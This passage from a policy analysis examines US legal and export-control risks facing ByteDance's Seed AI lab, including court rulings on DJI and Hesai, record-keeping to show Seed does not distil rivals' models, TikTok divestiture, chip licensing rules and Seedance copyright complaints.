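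DJI appealed to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, which ruled on August 14, 2026. DJI had said that it never received government help through a particular Chinese technology programme, but the Pentagon inferred that it was receiving the programme's benefits from a news article describing them. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Bradley Garcia (2026) accepted the inference and dismissed DJI's denial as a "self-serving assertion by counsel". But he reversed on another point. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and Friedman had supplied reasons of his own, which courts may not do. The case therefore went back to Friedman.

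Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Friedman had upheld its designation in 2025, partly because he found that a company need not supply the Chinese military to belong on the list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Constitution required the Pentagon to show Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. Hesai did not have to prove that its response would have changed the result. Garcia did not decide whether a company must supply the Chinese military to be listed.

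DJI had made a similar complaint and lost. It argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because it led the market. Hesai argued that it had lost the right to compete for government contracts, and that was enough. Todd (2026) reported in *Litigators of the Week* that neither victory took the company off the list. The Pentagon had already published a new list in June with new reasons for including both.

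The right Hesai won, to respond before a decision, could matter more to ByteDance than any internal policy, because it would let the company put sworn statements and logs into the record that a judge would later review. But the ruling concerned the Pentagon's list, and the other two kinds of designation work differently.

Xiaomi and DJI relied on the ordinary law on judicial review, but Congress has exempted export control decisions from that law. A company on the Entity List can still argue that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are much harder to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the same appeals court refused to suspend the listing of a Chinese textile company that Commerce had accused of using forced labour.

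Hesai's constitutional argument might also apply to the Entity List. Garcia relied on a 1971 Supreme Court case about a police chief who posted notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a named woman. The Entity List similarly restricts what suppliers may send to a named company. James Tysse, who argued Hesai's case, told Todd that the ruling could affect similar lists, though he has an interest in a broad reading. Commerce could answer that a foreign company has no right to American exports, or that warning the company would give it time to stockpile chips.

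Companies can challenge Treasury's blocking sanctions under ordinary law, but judges defer heavily to Treasury and can review classified evidence the company never sees. Treasury also has a better reason to act without warning, because a company could move its money first. Garcia discussed a case in which officials seized a yacht without notice because the owner might have moved it, and a bank balance is easier to move. ByteDance would therefore probably have to present its records to Commerce or Treasury after it was designated, unless it had volunteered them earlier.

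### Suppliers, cloud providers and investors

A cloud provider that signs a three-year contract with ByteDance must consider whether the US government might cut it short. Chip suppliers and the American investment firms that own ByteDance shares face a similar risk. Good evidence that Seed does not distil would reduce one source of that risk, which might get ByteDance better terms. This protection depends on each partner's own judgement rather than on any legal rule.

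The record's protection would mostly disappear once Washington acted. DJI told the court that one of its largest American contractors and another major client stopped buying after the Pentagon listed it. Tysse said the listing had hurt Hesai's share price and frightened customers. In both cases, customers reacted before a court had decided whether the Pentagon was right. Suppliers would have even less choice if ByteDance were put on the Entity List, because they would need a licence however good its records were.

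A cautious partner might ask ByteDance to promise in the contract that it has not trained on rivals' outputs. Such a promise would give the partner more to rely on than press reports of Zhang's remarks. ByteDance could safely sign only if it had good records, since a false promise would expose it to a claim for damages. Nothing public shows that a supplier, cloud provider or investor has yet asked for such a promise or changed its terms because of the rule.

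### Leaving out open-weight models

Seed's ban on distilling open-weight models protects the lab in case Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs. Without the ban, Seed might distill Kimi K3 and end up with a model that shows traces of Claude, even if nobody at the lab had ever opened a Claude account.

Under the clauses that require knowledge, it matters when a lab distilled K3. A lab that did so on the day of its release could say it had no reason to suspect the model's origins. A few days later, Michael Kratsios of the White House publicly accused Moonshot. The accusation does not prove that anyone misappropriated anything, but a lab that distilled K3 afterwards would find it hard to say that nobody had warned it.

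But the danger is fairly remote. To designate ByteDance on this basis, Treasury would have to trace information from Claude through two training runs at two companies and show that ByteDance knew where it came from. H.R. 8283, which covers only closed American models, would not apply.

The 2023 rule reportedly covered only GPT text, so Seed may not have broken any rule if it used outputs from rivals' open-weight models before July 2026. If it did use them, that data could still be in the models it sells today. To support a claim that its current models contain nothing from rivals, ByteDance would need records going back well before Zhang's speech.

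### What would count as documented

A speech by Zhu Wenjia and press accounts from unnamed insiders give an official little evidence of what a particular model was trained on.

The table compares what a sceptical official might ask for with what is public.

| Record | What it would need to contain | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Dated policy | The full text of each version, who it binds, and whether it covers using a rival's model to grade or filter data | Executives' statements that Seed does not distil; ByteDance's 2023 statements about its GPT ban; no text |
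| Data-provenance logs | The source of every dataset, including contractors' work, and the training runs that used it | None |
| API logs | Which staff queried which outside models, how often, and where the answers went | Press descriptions of monitoring tools; no logs |
| Exceptions and breaches | Every request for an exception, the decision, and every violation found | Pekingnology's account of proposals that management rejected; no list of violations |
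| Outside audit | An independent check of the logs against the models | None reported |

ByteDance may well have much of this internally. It has good reason not to publish it, since a full list of training data would reveal to competitors how Seed builds its models. It could still show the material to an auditor or an American agency in confidence, if Beijing allowed it.

Records made at the time are far better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. In 2023 ByteDance gave The Verge and AI Business different accounts of what it had used GPT's text for. With a provenance log from that spring, it could have shown which datasets contained GPT text and which models had used them.

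An official might also suspect ByteDance of editing its logs. ByteDance could address this by giving an outside auditor a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later changed a line, the code would no longer match. A matching code would prove that the log had not changed since that day, but not that it was accurate when ByteDance wrote it, so the auditor would still need to inspect the systems.

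### A hypothetical case of 200,000 exchanges

In an invented case, an American lab finds 200,000 exchanges with its model over 50 working days and traces the accounts to two Seed employees. Each employee averaged 2,000 exchanges a day, so they were evidently running a script. The lab reports them to the Commerce Department and publishes the figure.

Suppose first that ByteDance has good records. Its API logs confirm that the two employees sent the requests, which the policy they signed a year earlier forbids. According to the provenance logs, 180,000 of the answers came from an evaluation and never left the evaluation servers. The other 20,000 went into the training data for one unreleased experimental model. ByteDance deletes that model and the data, disciplines the employees and has an outside auditor check the account. It then sends Commerce sworn statements and the auditor's report before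 the committee votes.

The committee could still list ByteDance, because the exchanges happened and two Seed employees were responsible. But the departments would have specific evidence that the damage was small and that ByteDance had dealt with it. Treasury would have trouble using the clause on knowing receipt or use, because ByteDance stopped using the answers once it learned about them. Treasury could still use the clause on unauthorised access if the employees had used false names. If Washington did designate ByteDance, the company could explain in a petition exactly what had gone wrong and what it had done about it.

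The same records could hurt ByteDance. If its monitoring software had flagged the script in the second week and a manager had dismissed the alert, the log would show that ByteDance knew, or should have known, about the script for roughly eight weeks. No American lab could get such good evidence of what ByteDance knew from its own servers.

Now suppose the employees did the same things but ByteDance kept no usable records. It could say they broke the rule, and point to Zhang's reported remarks and Zhu's speech, but it couldn't show that most of the answers were for an evaluation or that the rest stayed out of its products. The American lab could show 200,000 dated requests from people whose job is to build a competing model, and officials could reasonably infer that Seed trained on all of the answers. They might also remember that ByteDance staff had reportedly discussed hiding their use of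 GPT. A judge could treat the company's denial much as Garcia treated DJI's.

ByteDance could still question the two employees and search their computers, but that might take months. If the committee voted in the meantime, ByteDance could use the findings only to request removal, which is much harder to win.

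## American risks the rule does not remove

Even if ByteDance proved that Seed has never distilled a rival's model, it could still face most of the American restrictions it faces now. Some depend on where the company is headquartered, and others on conduct unrelated to rivals' outputs.

### TikTok

Congress had passed a law naming ByteDance more than two years before Bessent threatened anyone over distillation. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024, gave the company 270 days to sell TikTok's US business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available could owe up to $5,000 for each American user. With about 170 million users, the maximum was

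170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion

No app store would risk that for one app, so the Act could shut TikTok down without fining ByteDance at all.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act. The justices accepted that China could use its power over ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, and did not require the government to prove that it had done so. TikTok had proposed a security agreement under which Oracle would hold American users' data and outsiders would inspect the app's code. TikTok said it had already spent about $2 billion on such measures. Officials replied that they could not verify compliance in a system that large, and the Court deferred to their judgement. US officials have therefore already rejected an offer of internal controls and outside inspection from ByteDance that was more detailed than anything the company has published about distillation.

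President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while investors negotiated. TikTok signed an agreement for an American joint venture in December 2025, according to NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025), and the deal closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, as Techdirt noted in July. That stake was deliberately kept below 20% because the Act treats an app as under a foreign adversary's control if owners from that country hold at least that much.

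ByteDance also kept TikTok's American advertising and e-commerce businesses, and it licenses the recommendation algorithm to the joint venture. The licence is probably the weakest part of the arrangement, because the Act requires a sale to end any "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation on the algorithm. Trump formally decided in September 2025 that the deal met the Act's conditions, but a later president or Congress might disagree.

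A separate law bans TikTok from federal devices. Government lawyers concluded in 2026 that the ban no longer applied to the app. Techdirt disagreed, because the ban also covers successor apps from ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited", and ByteDance still owns almost a fifth of the company that runs the app.

The 2024 Act matters for Seed too, because it covers apps and websites that ByteDance operates, not just TikTok. ByteDance's video editor CapCut disappeared from American app stores along with TikTok in January 2025. As worded, the Act could also cover Doubao if ByteDance launched the assistant in the United States, regardless of how the company trained the model.

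The sale also did not end TikTok's older legal problems. In August 2026 ByteDance and TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle a Justice Department case over children's privacy, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Settles Children's Privacy Case With US for USD400 Million* (2026). They had to pay $300 million immediately and the rest once a court lifted an earlier order against TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly. ByteDance is considering $70 billion of capital spending in a year, so it can easily afford the settlement, but it could not as easily afford to lose an entire market.

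### Rented chips in Norway and Iceland

The November 19 rule on overseas data centres is a more immediate problem for Seed. The clearest public example of its effect on ByteDance is in Norway, where the British company Nscale rents Nvidia chips to Spring, a ByteDance unit in Singapore. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* that Nscale must now apply for an American licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland.

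At one Norwegian site, Spring had access to 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 counts for about 36,000 units of total processing performance, so the site provided

2,304 × 36,000 ≈ 83 million units

or about seven times the rule's threshold of 12 million. Spring's address in Singapore does not help, because its ultimate parent is Chinese, and data centres must check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

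Spring accounted for roughly 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale expects its largest customer's share to fall below 20% this year as contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic grow. If BIS refuses the licence, Nscale will probably find another customer more easily than ByteDance will find other B200s. Nscale's lender, Macquarie, had already required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report suspicious configurations. A cautious business partner might want similar assurance from ByteDance, but a record of Seed's training data would not provide it, because the assurance concerns how hardware is used.

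The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its rule to restrict training language models such as ByteDance's Seed. It exempted recommender systems, so ByteDance can presumably keep renting American chips abroad to choose which videos people see.

Refusing to distil makes this restriction more expensive for ByteDance. Suppose Seed generates the 1,000 trillion tokens in Zhu's estimate with a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. The total is

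10¹⁵ × 2 × 50 billion = 10²⁶ operations

At 30% of their peak eight-bit speed, the 2,304 chips in Norway would need about a year to do this work. The 333 or so B200s that a data centre can provide without a licence would need about seven years. These estimates rest on rough assumptions, but a lab that gets its answers from Claude has Anthropic's computers do much of the work. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so an official could in principle give ByteDance credit for not distilling, though nothing in the rule requires it.

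### Chips ByteDance can buy

ByteDance can also buy some American chips outright, though both governments limit how many. In May 2026, Reuters' sources said the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that "very few" of the chips had shipped to China.

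A larger delivery followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). That is a useful supply, about 13 times the computing power the November rule allows a data centre to provide without a licence. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips the United States had licensed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

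James puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, which may be too low, at least for Tencent. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later said that Commerce had approved 150,000 AI chips for Tencent between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for all Chinese companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The committee's total may include other chip models. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips, so Commerce approved about a quarter.

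ByteDance may have to keep most of its H200s abroad, where the November rule restricts large data centres that serve Chinese companies. A licence to buy the chips may not allow ByteDance to use them together in a large data centre.

The conditions for buying chips also have little to do with distillation. Under the January rule in the Federal Register (2026), a chip's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. If American demand for the H200 fell, the cap would fall too, however well ByteDance documented its training. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

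The $100 billion that ByteDance was reportedly considering for 2027 would be four times its 2025 capital spending, according to 邓 and 张, but ByteDance cannot buy chips that BIS will not license. Its prospects also depend heavily on Seed. Zhu said in December that ByteDance had not invested in any outside developer of general-purpose language models, so that it could concentrate its resources. If Seed runs short of computing power, ByteDance has no stake in another such developer to fall back on.

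### Training on Chinese chips

Zhu also described a possible way out in that speech. Seed has pre-trained Seed-OSS, its 2025 open-weight model, on Chinese-made chips and plans to train larger models on them. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that the company sees this experience as preparation for the next generation of Chinese processors.

Seed-OSS was a modest model, however. It has 36 billion parameters, and Seed trained it on 12 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the pre-training took about

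6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

About 758 Nvidia H100 chips, the number a data centre can provide without a licence under the November rule, could do that in around 100 days if they ran at 40% of their peak sixteen-bit speed. The work on Seed-OSS proves that Seed's software can keep running on Chinese hardware throughout a long training run. Training ByteDance's reported 5-trillion-parameter model would need far more chips working together without constant failures, and the Seed-OSS work does not prove that ByteDance can do this on Chinese hardware.

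The supply of domestic chips may improve. Citic Securities, a Chinese brokerage cited by Yicai Global, forecasts that they will meet the training and everyday running needs of more large models in 2027. According to the same article, DeepSeek got up to 98.5% of a Huawei chip's theoretical performance on one operation used when a model reads a prompt. That is easier to achieve than an efficient training run across thousands of chips, but Chinese developers are improving the software they would need.

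Chinese chips carry some American risk too. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them. Zhu did not name the chips Seed used. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the November rule also tightens checks on foreign factories that make and package advanced chips for Chinese designers. The tighter checks leave ByteDance with fewer ways to have its own chip designs made abroad.

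### The Pentagon's list

ByteDance does not seem to be on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which grew from 134 to 188 names in the June 2026 update. Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, names Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and several others among the additions and says Tencent was listed in January 2025, but does not mention ByteDance. The article does not give all 188 names, but it is about China's biggest technology companies and is unlikely to have left out ByteDance if it were listed.

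The House committee's chip figures also suggest that ByteDance is not on the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies. The committee highlighted approvals for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the list. Commerce had reportedly cleared ByteDance to buy chips as well, and the committee would have had every reason to highlight that approval if ByteDance were listed.

The Pentagon could still add ByteDance to its list of Chinese military companies. Under section 1260H of the defence policy act for fiscal 2021, a listed company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States and do business commercially. It must also either be owned or controlled by the Chinese military or contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Links that count as contributing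 include a research partnership with China's industry ministry and government help under a military science programme.

ByteDance's advertising business would probably satisfy the requirement to operate in the United States. ByteDance's military links are less obvious. A Chinese state-backed fund owns 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and appoints a director, which worries American politicians, but the fund belongs to the civilian side of the state. The Pentagon would need other evidence of military links, such as a research project with the industry ministry. Whether Seed had distilled anything would not affect the decision.

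The list also changes with policy. The Pentagon briefly removed the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC in February 2026 and restored them in June, after critics in Washington objected. Courts have since required the Pentagon to give more explanation and notice, which would help ByteDance contest a listing but would not prevent one.

A listing would be damaging but survivable. According to Liu, Alibaba's shares fell only 1.43% the day after the June update, and Baidu's rose 0.52%. The Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent even though the company was on the list. Lawyers told Liu that the greater dangers were to a company's reputation and its future access to American investment.

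ByteDance already faces that second danger without a listing. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from many new investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That limit is about four times the compute used to pre-train Seed-OSS, and a flagship model with trillions of parameters would very probably exceed it. The rules generally don't affect existing shareholders, but they could stop an American fund from buying newly issued ByteDance shares. A lab that trained a smaller model on distilled answers might stay under the limit more easily than one that didn't distill.

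### Measures against Chinese models in general

American governments have usually restricted Chinese AI by country or by developer. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, from its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies in China and other countries the US considers adversaries, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

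States have their own bans. In January 2025 Texas barred DeepSeek's app and several other Chinese apps, including ByteDance's Lemon8, from government devices. The governor's stated concern was that Beijing could collect data through the apps, which applies whether or not a company's model distilled Claude.

Procurement bans would do Seed little direct harm, since few American officials use its models. But the Commerce Department could close the private market too. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit dealings in software and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if they pose an unacceptable security risk. In 2024 it used this power to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. Officials relied largely on the risk that Moscow could exploit the software, so Kaspersky's own good conduct was not enough to prevent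 the ban.

Applying the same power to Chinese open-weight models would be harder, because anyone can copy the files and many American startups already depend on them. Doubao would be an easier target because it runs on ByteDance's own servers and would receive users' questions directly, which makes it much more like TikTok than like a downloaded copy of Seed-OSS.

### The Seedance complaints

The dispute over Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video model, concerns training data that the no-distillation rule does not cover. Soon after the model's release in February 2026, users posted convincing clips of Hollywood stars and famous film characters. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of supplying Seedance with a pirated library of characters from Star Wars, Marvel and other series. Paramount also sent a letter, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios,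 demanded that ByteDance stop. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards.

The letters are accusations, and the studios cannot see Seedance's training data, just as Anthropic cannot see Moonshot's. But the outputs are better evidence here than in a distillation case, because a model is very unlikely to draw a recognisable Spider-Man without having been trained on pictures of him. The outputs don't show whether ByteDance took those pictures from pirated films, trailers or clips that users had uploaded to Douyin.

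Copyright law treats training a video model and the clips it generates as separate questions. A filter that rejects requests for Spider-Man can reduce infringing clips, but it does nothing about films ByteDance may already have copied for training. American courts have not settled when such copying is legal. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic, a prominent critic of distillation, then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, far more than TikTok paid over children's privacy.

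American studios can sue Chinese developers in American courts, as Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery did in September 2025 when they sued MiniMax in California over its video generator, Hailuo. A studio that won against ByteDance could claim up to $150,000 for each work the company had wilfully infringed, so a case over 1,000 films and episodes could cost up to $150 million. ByteDance has enough business in the United States to make such a judgment worth pursuing.

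The no-distillation rule may slightly increase this risk. A lab that cannot learn from rivals' outputs needs more data from elsewhere, much of which other people own. Zhu said Seed spends heavily on its own data pipelines and on buying data legally. Detailed records of those purchases could help ByteDance answer both the studios and the American AI labs, but only if they covered films, images and books as carefully as text from GPT or Claude.

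| Risk | What triggers it | Does a no-distillation record help? |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok divestiture law | ByteDance's ownership or operation of an app, or continued cooperation on TikTok's algorithm | No |
| Privacy enforcement | Mishandling users' data, especially children's | No |
| November data-centre rule | A Chinese parent company and more than 12 million units of computing power | Not under the rule's test; officials might consider it when reviewing a licence |
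| Limits on buying Nvidia chips | Export to a Chinese buyer, subject to caps and security conditions | Much the same |
| Warning about Huawei chips | Use of chips that may have been made in breach of export rules | No |
| Pentagon list | US operations combined with Chinese military ownership or links to the defence industry | No |
| Treasury investment rules | A Chinese company developing AI above a computing limit | No |
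| Procurement and software bans | The developer's country, or a named developer | No |
| Copyright claims over Seedance | Copying protected works in training or reproducing them in clips | Only if the same records also cover films, images and other data |
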